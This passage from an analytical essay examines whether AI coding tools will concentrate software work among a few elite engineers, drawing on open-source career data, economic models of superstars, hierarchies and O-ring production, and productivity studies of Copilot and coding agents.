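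Researchers could separate this kind of ownership from skill by moving engineers to unfamiliar code and seeing whether they kept their lead, but none of the studies above did this. In the 1966 experiment, part of the apparent difference between programmers came from how well they knew the shared computer, which is weak evidence that familiarity matters. Sackman and colleagues also found that scores on a written test of programming knowledge correlated with trainees' grades but not with experienced programmers' performance. They suggested that a general skill dominates at first and later splits into separate specialised skills. If they were right, a firm's best engineer on one system may be only average on another, and a firm that kept only a few stars would have to consider how much of its software they knew between them, as well as how talented they were.

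### Ten years of open-source careers

The longest test of whether individual differences last comes from open source. In *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) used public GitHub records from 2015 to September 2025 to reconstruct 102.2 million "works" by 6.15 million contributors, where a work is everything one person contributed to one project. They wanted to know whether the same people kept producing successful works, and whether generative AI had changed that.

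Programmers publish reusable pieces of software, called packages, which other programmers build into their own. Ibrahim and Zaki measured a work's success by counting the packages that came to rely on its project, directly or through one intermediate package, usually five years after the work began. They divided the credit among a project's contributors by their share of the commits, and compared each work with others from the same year and programming community. The study therefore concerns the impact of each work rather than the amount of code anyone wrote. It also covers a minority of contributors, because only 908,417 had worked on projects that publish packages. Even after five years, 63% of works had attracted no dependent packages, and so had no impact by this measure.

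If a person's works tend to have similar impact, there are two possible reasons. Something about the person may persist from project to project, or one success may lift the next few through publicity and then wear off. To separate them, Ibrahim and Zaki calculated how strongly the impacts of two works by the same person correlate when they are k works apart, and fitted the curve

r(k) = A + Bρᵏ

Here ρ is below 1, so the second term, which represents momentum, shrinks as the works get further apart. The constant A stays the same however far apart they are, so it represents the stable personal factor.

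In the main specification, the stable factor accounted for about a quarter of the variation in impact (A = 0.25). The estimate was the same for the other half of the contributors. The stable factor accounted for about a fifth of persistence (A/(A + B) = 0.19), and momentum accounted for the rest.

The estimate of a fifth is much less certain than the estimate of a quarter. Part of the dependency data is missing between January 2020 and August 2022, and Ibrahim and Zaki filled the gap by interpolation, which makes impact look smoother than it was and can be mistaken for momentum. When they left out the interpolated stretch, the stable factor's share of persistence rose to 0.35 in one half of the contributors and to 1.00 in the other. The two estimates also imply a correlation above 1, which is impossible, because if A is 0.25 and A/(A + B) is 0.19, then A + B is about 1.3. The curve reaches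 that value only at a distance of zero, where there are no pairs of works to compare. At every distance they could observe, the plateau dominated. The safer conclusion is that a lasting personal factor exists and explains a minority of the differences in impact.

### Skill or position

Ibrahim and Zaki call this factor "positional advantage" rather than ability. Suppose a contributor maintains a package that thousands of projects already use. When that person publishes another, many programmers hear about it immediately and have a reason to trust it, while a stranger's equally good package may sit unnoticed for years. The established contributor will have one success after another, and the curve will show a stable personal factor whether the cause is talent, reputation or a well-placed first project.

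Consistent with this reading, the stable factor looked larger when the researchers counted indirect dependents as well as direct ones, and when they gave people credit in every project to which they had contributed. Both measures depend on a person's position in the network of packages. Earlier research had also found that reviewers on GitHub accept code at different rates depending on the author's apparent gender and country, so success there does not depend only on the code. But the many works with no impact lower the estimate of the stable factor. The stable factor may therefore be larger than a quarter, while the part of it due to skill may be smaller than that.

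An engineer can also have a positional advantage within a firm, by owning an important system and being the person everyone consults. The employer benefits from that advantage for as long as the system matters and the engineer stays. It differs from general talent for software because the firm could recreate it by putting someone else in the position for a few years.

Luck also matters more than a list of achievements suggests. A contributor's most successful work was almost equally likely to be any of their works, with a slight lean towards the early ones. Someone who hires a developer because of one famous package is therefore relying on a single result that depended partly on luck. A long record is a better guide. When each contributor's works were randomly split in half, the correlation between the average impact of the two halves was 0.29 for contributors with at least three works and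 0.53 for those with at least ten.

### Before and after ChatGPT

If AI had started to favour a few engineers by 2023, the stable factor might have begun to account for more of the variation in impact. Ibrahim and Zaki tested this by comparing the same people's works from 2015–2019 with those from January 2023 onwards. Among the 421 contributors with long enough careers in both periods, in the half of the data reserved for the final test, the stable factor's share of the variation rose from 0.29 to 0.38.

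But the contributors had also grown older, and careers can become more settled with age. So Ibrahim and Zaki looked at an earlier group, which had joined GitHub in 2015–2016, and split their careers at July 2017, long before ChatGPT. The stable factor's share rose by a similar amount in this group. After subtracting that rise, the shift in the AI era was +0.03 (95% interval −0.22 to +0.23).

The estimated change in the stable factor's share is close to zero, but the interval is very wide. The share started at 0.29 and could have nearly doubled or almost disappeared. The study gives no sign that AI changed who succeeds, but it rules out only an enormous change. Ibrahim and Zaki conclude that the same people stayed on top, but their evidence for this is fairly weak. The correlation between contributors' estimated personal factors before and after was 0.30, compared with 0.40 for the earlier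 group.

The study's dates limit what it can show about AI agents even more than the width of the interval does. This comparison measured each work's impact two years after the work began, and the data end in September 2025, so only works begun by about September 2023 have a full two years of data. That was well before interactive agents spread. The study also had no data on who used AI, and it excluded everyone who started a career after ChatGPT appeared. Repeating it with later data would be difficult because GitHub removed commit authors from its public record in October 2025.

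### How much a firm could select for

The first premise is true in a weak form, since engineers differ and part of the difference lasts. On set tasks, about half the variation in performance comes from consistent differences between people, at least over a few weeks. A firm's own records may show an equally large personal share, but that share also includes the effects of the job, the code someone owns and the work the manager assigns. A firm can select engineers for skill and still benefit from that skill when they move to a new project, but it benefits from the other advantages only while they stay in the positions that produced them.

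There is little support for the strong claim that a permanent class of engineers each do the work of ten typical colleagues. If a typical engineer in the fastest quarter is two to three times as fast as one in the slowest quarter, the gap between the fastest quarter and the middle must be smaller. The main limitation is that the experiments used small, well-defined tasks. Engineers may differ more in design and judgement, where a weaker engineer might never find the solution that a stronger one sees, but nobody has measured these differences over many comparable projects.

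Suppose a firm with 100 engineers wants to keep only its best ten, who each produce twice the firm's average. That is probably an overestimate for ordinary coding. Those ten produce 20% of the firm's software, so AI would have to multiply their output by five for the firm to produce as much as before. The best ten could not each produce ten times the average unless the other 90 produced nothing.

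The firm would also have to identify the right ten. With a year or two of results on work of varying difficulty, it could probably pick out a few exceptional engineers and a few very weak ones, but its ranking of the people in between would depend partly on luck. Some of the ten it kept would be ordinary engineers who had had a good year.

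## Economic models of why a tool might favour the best

If AI made every engineer five times as productive, the firm of 100 could keep up its output with either its best ten engineers or any twenty average ones. It would prefer the ten only if they cost less than the twenty. The argument for keeping a few experts is much stronger if the tool multiplies the best engineers' output by more than everyone else's. Several economic models show how a technology can do this, but most predate AI coding tools, and each depends on conditions that software work may not meet.

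### One person who can serve everyone

In *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), Sherwin Rosen explained why a few performers earn far more than others who are nearly as good. Before recordings, a singer could fill one hall a night, and people who couldn't get a ticket went to hear someone else. Selling a recording to one more listener costs almost nothing and takes none of the singer's time. If most listeners slightly prefer the best singer, most buy that singer's recording, so a small difference in talent produces a large difference in earnings.

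Rosen's model requires sellers to be imperfect substitutes, so that two mediocre singers don't add up to a good one, and a low cost of serving each extra customer. Perri (2012), in *A Competitive Model of (Super)Stars*, adds that in Rosen's model this cost is lower for better sellers. Perri also argues that, contrary to Rosen's main result, small differences in quality may not lead to large differences in earnings, and that a few sellers can take most of the earnings even in markets that lack Rosen's conditions.

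Software met the condition of easy copying long before AI. Thousands of projects can use the same package, and its author does no extra work when another project adopts it. With AI, one engineer can also direct many agents, but must instruct each one, answer its questions and check its changes. If each agent takes 20 minutes of an eight-hour day, the engineer can supervise at most 24. Supervising agents is therefore more like managing people than selling recordings, because a slightly better engineer has no more hours in the day.

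Some of an expert's work with agents does come close to Rosen's case. An engineer may write the tests that every change must pass, or the standing instructions that every agent in the firm reads. These guide thousands of agent runs without taking more of the engineer's time, so being slightly better at writing them could matter a great deal. But they also improve the work of weaker engineers' agents. Very few people would then make the firm's main technical decisions, while the amount of software each engineer ships might become more equal.

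Supervising agents would create superstars if each extra agent took almost none of the engineer's attention and several adequate engineers could not match one excellent engineer. Evidence that the twentieth agent takes as much of an engineer's time as the first would count against this model, as would evidence that slightly weaker engineers with agents ship nearly as much good software as the best.

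### Experts who handle the exceptions

Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production*, assumes that experts' time is scarce. It is hard to tell in advance who can solve a problem, so an efficient firm has its production workers try every problem first. They learn to solve the common ones and pass the rest up to specialists, who then spend their time only on work that needs them.

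The number of people one expert can support follows from a simple time budget. Let h be the expert time that one question takes, as a fraction of the time a junior engineer spends on a task. Let u be the share of tasks that juniors can't finish alone. If each junior takes on one task a day, each uses h × u of the expert's day on average. An expert with n juniors has no time left when

n × h × u = 1, so n = 1 / (h × u)

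Suppose each person attempts one task a day, juniors get stuck on half of theirs, and answering a question takes an expert a tenth of a day. Each junior then needs a twentieth of the expert's time, so one expert can support 20 juniors. If the expert can solve 90% of all tasks, the 20 juniors finish 18 tasks a day with help. If all 21 people worked alone, they would finish about 11.

Suppose AI lets the juniors solve more by themselves, so that they get stuck on only 20% of tasks. Each expert can then support 50 juniors instead of 20. A firm with 1,000 juniors used to need 50 experts and now needs 20. It could save money by dismissing the other 30 experts, or it could keep all 50 and expand to 2,500 juniors.

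| | Before AI | Same number of juniors | Same number of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juniors | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| Experts | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| Experts' share of engineers | 4.8% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

Either way, a smaller share of the engineers handles the hard problems. But neither outcome resembles Miessler's forecast that companies will keep only their best tenth. If the firm doesn't grow, the people it no longer needs are experts.

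The gain in span disappears if questions take longer. Juniors who bring only the hardest problems, or code they didn't write and can't explain, might need a quarter of a day of the expert's time per question. With juniors stuck on 20% of tasks, the span would be 20 again.

The formula also assumes that workers know when they are stuck. An AI agent may return faulty code and report that the task is finished. If the expert therefore has to inspect every task, u is effectively 100%. If h is still a tenth of a day, the span is only 10, no matter how rarely the agent makes mistakes.

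In this model, a smaller share of engineers handles the hard problems and decisions when AI reduces the total expert time each junior needs. Jobs become concentrated as well only if the firm has little more software to build, or if AI replaces the juniors. The model would look doubtful for software if juniors using AI needed much less help but firms still had as many experts per junior years later.

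### Agents that work alone and tools that only advise

Garicano's model predates AI and includes only humans. Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, add AI agents that all have the same fixed knowledge. A person's knowledge is the share of problems they can solve. Which people the AI favours depends on whether it is autonomous. An autonomous agent can do tasks as a junior would or answer questions as an expert would, while a non-autonomous AI can only answer questions.

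Experts can use autonomous agents as cheap workers. Suppose each agent attempts one task a day, solves half of its tasks, and passes the rest to an expert, who spends a tenth of a day on each. An expert who can solve 90% of tasks can support 20 agents and finish 18 tasks a day with them. In the model, renting an agent costs as much as it could produce alone, which is half a task a day. The 20 agents cost 10 tasks' worth of output, and competition between firms means the expert earns the other 8. An engineer who can solve 80% of tasks finishes 16 with the same number of agents and earns 6.

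In general, an expert with knowledge s who supervises agents with knowledge a earns

w = n × (s − a), where n = 1 / (h × (1 − a))

The effect of better agents on pay is less obvious. With h at 0.1, pay measured in finished tasks a day changes as follows.

| Share of tasks the engineer can solve | Pay when agents solve 50% | Pay when agents solve 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| 90% | 8.0 | 5.0 |
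| 99% | 9.8 | 9.5 |

The better agents need help less often, so each expert can supervise 50 of them instead of 20. They also cost more to rent, and the expert adds less to each one's work. The engineer who solves 80% of tasks is now no more capable than an agent and earns the same. The best engineer loses almost nothing, and the earnings gap between the engineers who solve 99% and 90% of tasks grows from 1.8 to 4.5. An engineer can therefore gain when agents first arrive and lose later as the agents improve.

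In Ide and Talamàs's model, autonomous agents always benefit the most knowledgeable people compared with a world without AI, as long as some problems remain beyond the agents and questions don't take too much time. Anyone who knows exactly as much as the agents loses. Whether the least knowledgeable people gain or lose depends on how good the agents are. Weak agents compete with them for simple tasks and draw the best experts away to supervise agents, so those still doing simple tasks get help from less knowledgeable people. Ide and Talamàs cite a similar change in investment banking, where junior analysts have become more distant from senior partners as AI takes over work that once brought them together.

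Strong autonomous agents can instead answer a junior's questions cheaply. In one illustration, Ide and Talamàs set the agents' knowledge at 42.5%, and only the most knowledgeable people gained. At 85%, the people at both ends gained and those in the middle lost. This is another way the best engineers can gain without everyone below them losing, and it makes average engineers more vulnerable than beginners.

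An AI that can only advise doesn't compete with people for simple tasks. A junior who can solve half of all tasks can use it to solve as many as the AI can, while an expert who knows more than the AI learns nothing from it. The AI also competes with experts to provide help. The least knowledgeable people therefore benefit most. Total output is lower than with autonomous agents, however, because the AI can't do tasks on its own.

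Ide and Talamàs note that GitHub Copilot was originally an adviser. Agents that open pull requests are closer to the autonomous case, and most current tools fall between the two. So even if autocomplete mainly helped weaker engineers, agents could still favour stronger ones. Existing experiments can't settle this, because more than 70% of those covered in *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) used simple, well-defined tasks. Novices tended to gain most on these tasks, but results on complex ones were mixed.

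A weakness of the model is that it ranks all knowledge on a single scale, so a person who knows more than an agent can solve everything the agent can. A real agent may write a difficult algorithm but fail to anticipate that customers will type gate codes into the courier note. A junior who knows the firm's customers could catch that mistake even if the agent is better at almost everything else. Where such knowledge matters, ranking engineers from weakest to strongest is a poor way to predict who benefits.

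The model would be hard to defend if the weakest engineers gained most from autonomous agents that were no better than a weak engineer. Demirer and colleagues found larger percentage gains among less active developers, but that isn't a direct test, because a less active developer may be highly knowledgeable and a person supervised the agents.

### When one bad step spoils the product

The models so far explain why one expert might direct many workers, whereas *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) explains why experts might work with one another. The name refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because one kind, the O-rings, malfunctioned in the cold.

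In Kremer's model, a product needs n tasks, and a worker's skill q is the share of the product's value that survives that worker's task. Leaving out equipment, the output is

y = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ × n × B

where B is the output per worker when everyone performs perfectly. Quality multiplies, so small weaknesses accumulate. If five people each do their step at 0.90, the product keeps 0.90⁵ = 0.59 of its value. If they each work at 0.99, it keeps 0.95. A 10% difference in individual skill becomes a 61% difference in the result, and a team can't fix a bad step by giving it to two mediocre people.

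Firms that already have skilled workers therefore gain most from hiring another. In a team with four people at 0.99 and one at 0.90, replacing the weaker person with someone at 0.99 raises the product's value from 0.86 to 0.95. In a team of five people at 0.90, replacing one of them with the same hire raises it from 0.59 to 0.65. The stronger team gains nearly 50% more from the hire, so it can outbid the weaker one, and workers of similar skill end up together.

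But when skills are close, grouping engineers by skill adds little to total output. Suppose five engineers with a skill of 0.99 and five with a skill of 0.90 form two teams of five. One strong team and one weak team produce 1.54 in total, while two teams that split the strong engineers as evenly as possible produce 1.50. When the work has two steps, the gain from grouping is exactly the square of the difference in skill. If engineers in the same firm are fairly alike, as the Coding War Games suggested, a firm gains little from rearranging them into elite teams.

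In Kremer's kind of concentration, the strong engineers gather in certain firms or teams, where output per person is high and fairly equal. The other engineers still have jobs, but they work with one another. This also differs from having a few people do most of the work. An elite firm might employ very few people while the industry employs as many as before.

Software meets the model's condition when one mistake can ruin everything else, as it might in a payment system, but not when a team can quickly find a fault and undo the commit. Tests and reviews make each step depend less on the quality of the others, because a later step can repair an earlier mistake.

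Kremer also considers work done in stages, where people drop an item once they notice it is spoiled. In that case, the best people should do the last stages. Suppose a firm wants 90 finished features, each needing a stint of writing and a stint of final checking. One engineer succeeds 99% of the time and the other 90%, and a failure at either stage ruins the feature. If the stronger engineer writes and the weaker one checks, the firm needs 201 stints on average. If they swap, the firm needs 192, because fewer features fail after someone has written them. This is a reason to expect experts to move towards final approval as AI writes more of the code.

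AI that performs some steps well makes skill in the other steps more valuable. If four of the five steps rise from 0.90 to 0.99, an improvement in the fifth is worth 46% more than before. Steps done badly make skill in the others less valuable. In Kremer's example, halving everyone's skill in two tasks cuts both output and the return to skill in all the other tasks by 75%. So an excellent engineer adds little at a firm that chooses the wrong features and can't release them reliably.

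To sort workers by skill, employers must also be able to recognise it. In a version of the model where employers see only an imperfect test score, they treat part of a high score as luck and pay everyone closer to the average. The programmers in Nichols's course changed rank so much between assignments that a firm would need a long record of results to sort its engineers by skill.

Some evidence shows sorting by skill across the wider economy. Kremer and Maskin (1996), in *Wage Inequality and Segregation by Skill*, found that as wage inequality grew in the United States, Britain and France, high- and low-skill workers became more separated into different firms. In software, it would be evidence against the model if the same engineers shipped as much reliable work in mixed teams as in separate strong and weak ones.

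### Which part of the job the tool removes

In *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025), the effect of automation on an occupation depends on whether it takes over the tasks that require expertise or the ones that don't. Every worker must be able to do all the tasks that remain. If a machine takes over the easy tasks, everyone who stays must be good at the hard ones, so fewer people qualify and their pay rises. If it takes over the hard tasks, more people can do the job and its pay falls.

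Computers took over routine tasks from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks, but the effects differed. Accounting clerks lost tasks such as basic bookkeeping, and their remaining work involved solving problems and making decisions. For inventory clerks, the routine tasks were the more expert part of the job, and much of what remained was counting, stocking and weighing goods.

| Change from 1980 to 2018 in the United States | Accounting clerks | Inventory clerks |
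|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 1.62 million to 1.11 million | 0.54 million to 1.48 million |
| Typical real hourly pay | $13.07 to $18.17 | $14.30 to $12.43 |

The pattern also held across 303 occupations. Autor and Thompson compared old and new job descriptions to see which tasks had appeared or disappeared. They measured expertise by the words in the descriptions, assuming that experts use rare words specific to their field. Removing less expert tasks was associated with higher pay and fewer jobs, while removing expert tasks was associated with lower pay and more jobs. In MIT Sloan's account, Thompson gives the example of taxi drivers, whose knowledge of local streets lost its value when satellite navigation arrived. Their pay fell, but many more people became drivers.

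Occupations that lost tasks tended to shrink, regardless of the kind of task they lost, so removing expert work doesn't guarantee more jobs. Autor and Thompson also acknowledge that the explanation for the accounting clerks is open to question. Employers may have needed fewer clerks because each got more done, not because fewer people qualified.

Coding can be the routine part of one software job and the expert part of another. For a senior engineer who designs systems, writing the code is often the easier part. If AI takes it over, the remaining work requires more expertise, so pay should rise and fewer people should qualify. For someone who builds simple internal tools to a clear specification, knowing how to code was the main barrier to entry. AI lowers that barrier, so office workers who understand the firm's needs can build the tools themselves.

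Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, argue that the same technology can raise the barriers to elite occupations and open others to more people. There could then be fewer professional engineers but more people making software. Researchers would find concentration if they studied job titles, but might find the opposite if they studied who publishes software.

This model supports the prediction that software work will concentrate among a few experts if AI removes mostly routine work and leaves design and judgement to people. If pay for experienced engineers fell while more people with less training entered the same jobs, that would suggest AI had removed the expert work instead.

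### Checking the prediction against pay

If agents turn small differences in talent into large differences in reward, engineers' pay should become more unequal. Nobody seems to have published data good enough to test this. The US government's main survey of pay by occupation leaves out stock grants, which are a large part of senior engineers' pay at big technology companies. Pay figures that engineers submit to websites include stock, but they come only from engineers who choose to take part. A rise in the share price also widens the gap between people with large and small grants, even if their work hasn't changed.

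Layoffs can hide the effect as well. Suppose five engineers earn $100,000, $120,000, $150,000, $200,000 and $400,000. The best-paid earns 2.7 times the median. If the firm dismisses the two lowest-paid, the median rises to $200,000 and the ratio falls to 2, although the remaining three earn the same as before.

A sound test would track the same engineers' total pay in the years before and after their firms adopted agents, valuing each stock grant at its price on the day it was awarded. It would also need a measure of skill from before adoption, to distinguish higher pay for talent from higher pay because few people had learned the new tools early. Even then, a wider pay gap wouldn't prove Rosen's explanation. Ide and Talamàs predict a wider gap for a different reason, and Perri showed that superstar earnings can arise without Rosen's conditions.

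### If AI outperforms the best engineers

Experts gain in these models because they can do something the AI can't. Garicano (2025), in *Discussion of AI in the Knowledge Economy*, considers what happens when AI knows more than nearly everyone. The outcome then depends largely on whether there is enough computing power to pursue every worthwhile project.

If projects outnumber the agents available to do them, computing power still has a price and people are still worth employing. People take on tasks and ask the AI about the ones they can't solve. Suppose the AI can solve 99% of tasks and each question takes a tenth of a day of its time. By Ide and Talamàs' formula, where a solved task is worth 1, an engineer who could solve half of all tasks alone would earn 0.94 with the AI's help, and one who could solve 90% would earn 0.98. The second engineer would produce 80% more than the first without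 help but earn only 4% more with it, so a firm would have little reason to prefer the stronger engineer.

If computing power outstrips the supply of projects, the price of computing power falls to zero, and everyone who knows less than an autonomous AI agent becomes unemployed. Work would be concentrated among the very few people who can still solve something the AI can't. Once the AI surpassed them too, no human work would remain. Garicano calls this outcome a full dystopia, or perhaps a utopia. If the AI could only advise, people would keep their jobs and their pay would become more equal.

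In Rosen's model, the AI would now be the superstar. Anyone with enough computing power can run another copy of the best system, so a slightly better system could win most of the market. Ide and Talamàs likewise expect firms to use only the most advanced AI unless a weaker one needs much less computing power. The rewards would go to the owners of AI and computing power, so any concentration would be among companies instead of engineers.

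Autor and Thompson's reasoning implies that any tasks left to people would require less expertise than before. More people could do them and pay would fall, although the loss of so many other tasks might still reduce the number of jobs.

In Kremer's model, one weaker step lowers the value of the whole product, so a firm would not use a person for a step that AI does better. People would remain only where the law or customers required them, for example to approve a release and take responsibility for it. Care in that step would be worth more than ever because every other step would be close to perfect. A few people would do almost all the human work left in software if each could approve releases for hundreds of products, but many more would be needed if each approval took days.

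## Who gains most from the tools

The second premise is that AI tools raise the best engineers' contribution most. This can be true in units of output but false in percentages, as in the invented team where AI doubled the top two engineers' output and tripled everyone else's. Ide and Talamàs's model predicts that AI that only advises will help weaker engineers most, while autonomous agents may help stronger ones more. Studies of real developers have produced conflicting results, partly because researchers define a strong engineer differently.

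### Autocomplete at three companies

The best experimental evidence that the tools narrow the gap between developers comes from *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025). The paper analyses three randomised experiments with GitHub Copilot in 2022 and 2023, when it only suggested code as a developer typed. Microsoft offered Copilot to about half of 1,746 developers, most of them in the United States. Accenture offered it, along with a training session, to 61% of 320 developers in Southeast Asia. An unnamed Fortune 100 electronics manufacturer invited all 3,054 developers in its experiment to use it, but in random order, so some teams started six weeks before others.

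Two weeks into the Microsoft experiment, only 8.5% of the developers invited to use Copilot had signed up. Two reminders the following February raised the figure to 42.5%. Comparing everyone invited with everyone else would therefore understate Copilot's effect on the people who used it. Cui and colleagues corrected for this by dividing the difference in output by the difference in use. For example, if an invited group completes 10% more work and 40% of its members use Copilot because of the invitation, those users must have gained about 25%.

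Calculated this way, Copilot raised the number of pull requests its users completed each week by 26%. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 6% to 46%, because developers' output varies so much from week to week. Cui and colleagues compared gains between groups of developers only at Microsoft, the one company for which they knew developers' length of service and job level.

| Developers at Microsoft | Gain in pull requests, lower group | Gain in pull requests, higher group | Probability of so large a difference by chance |
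|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter or longer service | 39% | 13% | 21% |
| Junior or senior level | 40% | 7% | 13% |
| Fewer or more pull requests before the experiment | 33% | 24% | 65% |

All three differences point towards levelling, but each could easily be due to chance. The smallest difference is between developers who had completed few pull requests before the experiment and those who had completed many, which is the comparison closest to the premise.

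Developers with short service at Microsoft could still be experienced programmers. The cutoff between short and long service was somewhere between two and four years, so a programmer with twenty years' experience who had joined the year before fell in the lower group. Long-serving developers were more likely to try Copilot and then drop it. Cui and colleagues counted anyone who had ever tried it as a user, so the long-serving group's measured gain understates the gain for those who kept using it.

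### A hundred thousand developers on GitHub

Demirer and colleagues studied later tools and a much larger sample. They followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers for 30 weeks after each started using a tool, and compared them with similarly active developers from a year earlier. Autocomplete raised weekly commits by about 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the total increase to about 140%, and commits written by autonomous agents brought it to 180%.

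Demirer and colleagues ran the same comparison on two products without AI to check whether developers had taken up the AI tools just as they were about to get busy. Subscribers to GitHub Pro, a paid account, showed no lasting rise in commits. Among adopters of Docker, which packages software so that it runs the same way on different machines, commits settled about 23% higher. Interactive agents alone raised commits by 109%, so most of the effect would remain even if the whole Docker rise came from developers adopting it just before a busy period.

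Developers who had been less active before adoption gained more in percentage terms. The last two rows of this table are rough calculations from the percentages and each group's average commits before adoption.

| Rise in weekly commits | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least active quarter | 85% | 217% | 105% |
| Second quarter | 26% | 113% | 35% |
| Third quarter | 21% | 79% | 17% |
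| Most active quarter | 21% | 62% | 7% |
| Most active quarter's share of commits, before and after | 67%, 66% | 77%, 74% | 78%, 75% |
| Lead of most active quarter over least active, before and after | 24, 28 | 20, 32 | 20, 21 |

Before using interactive agents, the four groups averaged 0.4, 1.5, 4.2 and 20.7 commits a week. Applying the percentages gives 1.3, 3.2, 7.5 and 33.5 afterwards. The most active quarter's share of commits falls slightly, but its lead over the least active quarter grows from about 20 commits a week to 32. The ratio between those two groups' averages falls from about 52 to 1 to about 26 to 1.

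These figures are illustrative, because Demirer and colleagues' percentages weight each person equally and don't measure the growth of each group's total. If the busiest people in the most active quarter of developers gained less than 62%, that group's total grew by less than the calculation assumes, and its share fell further.

The results look very different from Alfred Lin's estimate that the best builders gain several-fold and the median builder only 10–20%. The two middle quarters gained 113% and 79%, and the most active quarter averaged 62%. But a quarter is a broad group. The most active quarter could still average 62% if the top 5% of all developers had tripled their commits and the rest of that quarter had gained only about 28%. Nothing in the data suggests such a sudden reversal near the top, but the published averages don't rule it out.

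### From commits to releases

The percentages shrink as the work moves from lines of code to finished software, so a developer who writes eight times as much code publishes fewer than eight times as many versions.

| Rise after adoption | Autocomplete | Interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
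| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

Together the tools raised releases by about 30%. Autonomous agents add nothing to that figure because they can't publish a release themselves. The estimate covers only developers who had published something in the weeks before adoption, which excludes most developers. But Demirer and colleagues found a similar fall-off among developers at all levels of earlier activity, including the busiest.

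Their explanation is that each stage combines the output of the stage before with human work that AI has not made faster. If output from the earlier stage grows by a factor A, output at the next stage grows by a factor

G = (θAᵖ + 1 − θ)^(1/p), where p = (σ − 1)/σ

θ measures how strongly a stage depends on what it receives, and σ measures how easily extra material can replace human effort. A σ below 1 means each is of limited use without more of the other, as with bricks and bricklayers. The values that best fit the autocomplete results are θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which give p = −3. Starting from the 228% rise in lines of code, the formula gives increases of 54% for files, 30% for commits, 19% for pull requests, 13% for projects and 9% for releases. All of these except the pull request figure are close to the measured values.

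The formula also implies a limit on what faster coding can achieve. If A becomes infinite, G rises only to 0.25^(−1/3), or 1.59, so unlimited code would raise output at the next stage by 59%. After the remaining stages, releases would be about 9% higher, almost the same as the formula gives for the 228% rise. A tool that only writes code has therefore already achieved nearly everything it can. Interactive agents exceed this limit because they also help with commits and pull requests. Demirer and colleagues describe the model as highly stylised, and a model with two adjustable numbers can fit a declining series fairly easily, but the measured decline doesn't depend on the model.

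The number of apps released can rise without people using more software. New iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before the spread of agents to about 100,000 in April 2026. Each month's new apps still received about the same total number of ratings in their first three months, and the share with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. Either the extra apps are poor or users haven't found them. App store figures also leave out the software that firms build for their own use, which is much of what engineers are paid to write.

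A firm deciding whom to keep would estimate its top engineers' output very differently depending on whether it used commits or releases. Suppose the most active quarter of its engineers does 40% of the work. If agents raise that group's output by 62%, the increase found in its commits, the group can produce 65% of what the whole firm produced before. If agents raise it by 20%, the increase found in releases across all developers, the group can produce 48%. In both cases, a firm that dismissed everyone else would ship less than it did without AI, and it would lose the engineers whose output had risen by the largest percentage.

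### Studies in which experience pays

Demirer and colleagues sorted people by how much work they had been doing, but researchers who sorted developers by experience have found the opposite pattern. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a program to recognise Python code written by AI. Their human examples came mainly from 2018, before capable tools existed. To create matching AI examples, they had one language model describe each piece of code in English and another write new code from the description. They used the program to estimate how much of each GitHub developer's code came from AI, then compared the same person's output in quarters of heavier and lighter AI use.

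The final version, which appeared in Science in 2026, covers about 160,000 developers and more than 30 million contributions. According to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*, less experienced programmers used AI for 37% of their code, compared with 27% for experienced programmers. AI had raised output by 3.6% by the end of 2024, and experienced programmers accounted for the entire gain. Daniotti says there that beginners "hardly benefit at all".

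This is fairly strong evidence that using AI more doesn't necessarily mean gaining more from it. It is weaker evidence about cause, since developers may turn to AI in the months when they have the most code to write. Daniotti and colleagues acknowledge that they did not design the study mainly to identify causal effects. Their measure also shows no gain for a beginner who finishes the usual amount of work in half the time. The data end in 2024, just before interactive agents spread.

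Suproteem Sarkar, an economist at the University of Chicago, studied agents using data from Cursor. Organisations merged 39% more pull requests after Cursor introduced its agent, according to Plushcap, a site that summarises companies' technical posts. Developers accepted the agent's code 6% more often for each standard deviation of extra work experience. RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* adds a likely reason. More experienced developers were more likely to have the agent draw up a plan before writing code, and those who did accepted more of what it wrote.

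At Microsoft, long-serving developers had accepted slightly fewer of Copilot's autocomplete suggestions than newer ones. The contrast with agents fits the idea that using an agent well takes a skill autocomplete doesn't require, which is describing a task clearly enough for someone else to do it. But acceptance is only an indirect measure of output. Experienced developers may accept more of an agent's code because they gave it better instructions or because they can recognise sound code sooner, and neither explanation establishes how much more they ship. The 39% rise was measured across whole organisations, and about a quarter of the agent's users were not software engineers.

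*Task Efficiency and Signaling in the Age of GenAI* (Ye, 2025) examined open-source projects owned by American public companies before and after Copilot's launch in June 2022. Copilot worked better in some programming languages than in others, so developers who already used those languages had more to gain. Ye compared the quarter of developers with the most to gain against the rest. Coding activity rose about 9% more among senior developers than among juniors, with seniors defined as those who had been on GitHub for longer than the median.

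Ye's explanation is that juniors with a career to build put their effort into something else, not that they were worse at using the tool. Once AI can produce competent code for anyone, writing it no longer proves much to a future employer. The juniors with the most to gain from Copilot started more novel projects than seniors did. When they moved to another firm, the more innovative juniors tended to get promotions, while those who had only written code tended to move down. A count of coding activity would make this shift look like a failure to benefit from AI. Open source probably exaggerates the effect, because anyone can inspect the work there, whereas only colleagues see a firm's private code.

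### Experts working on their own code

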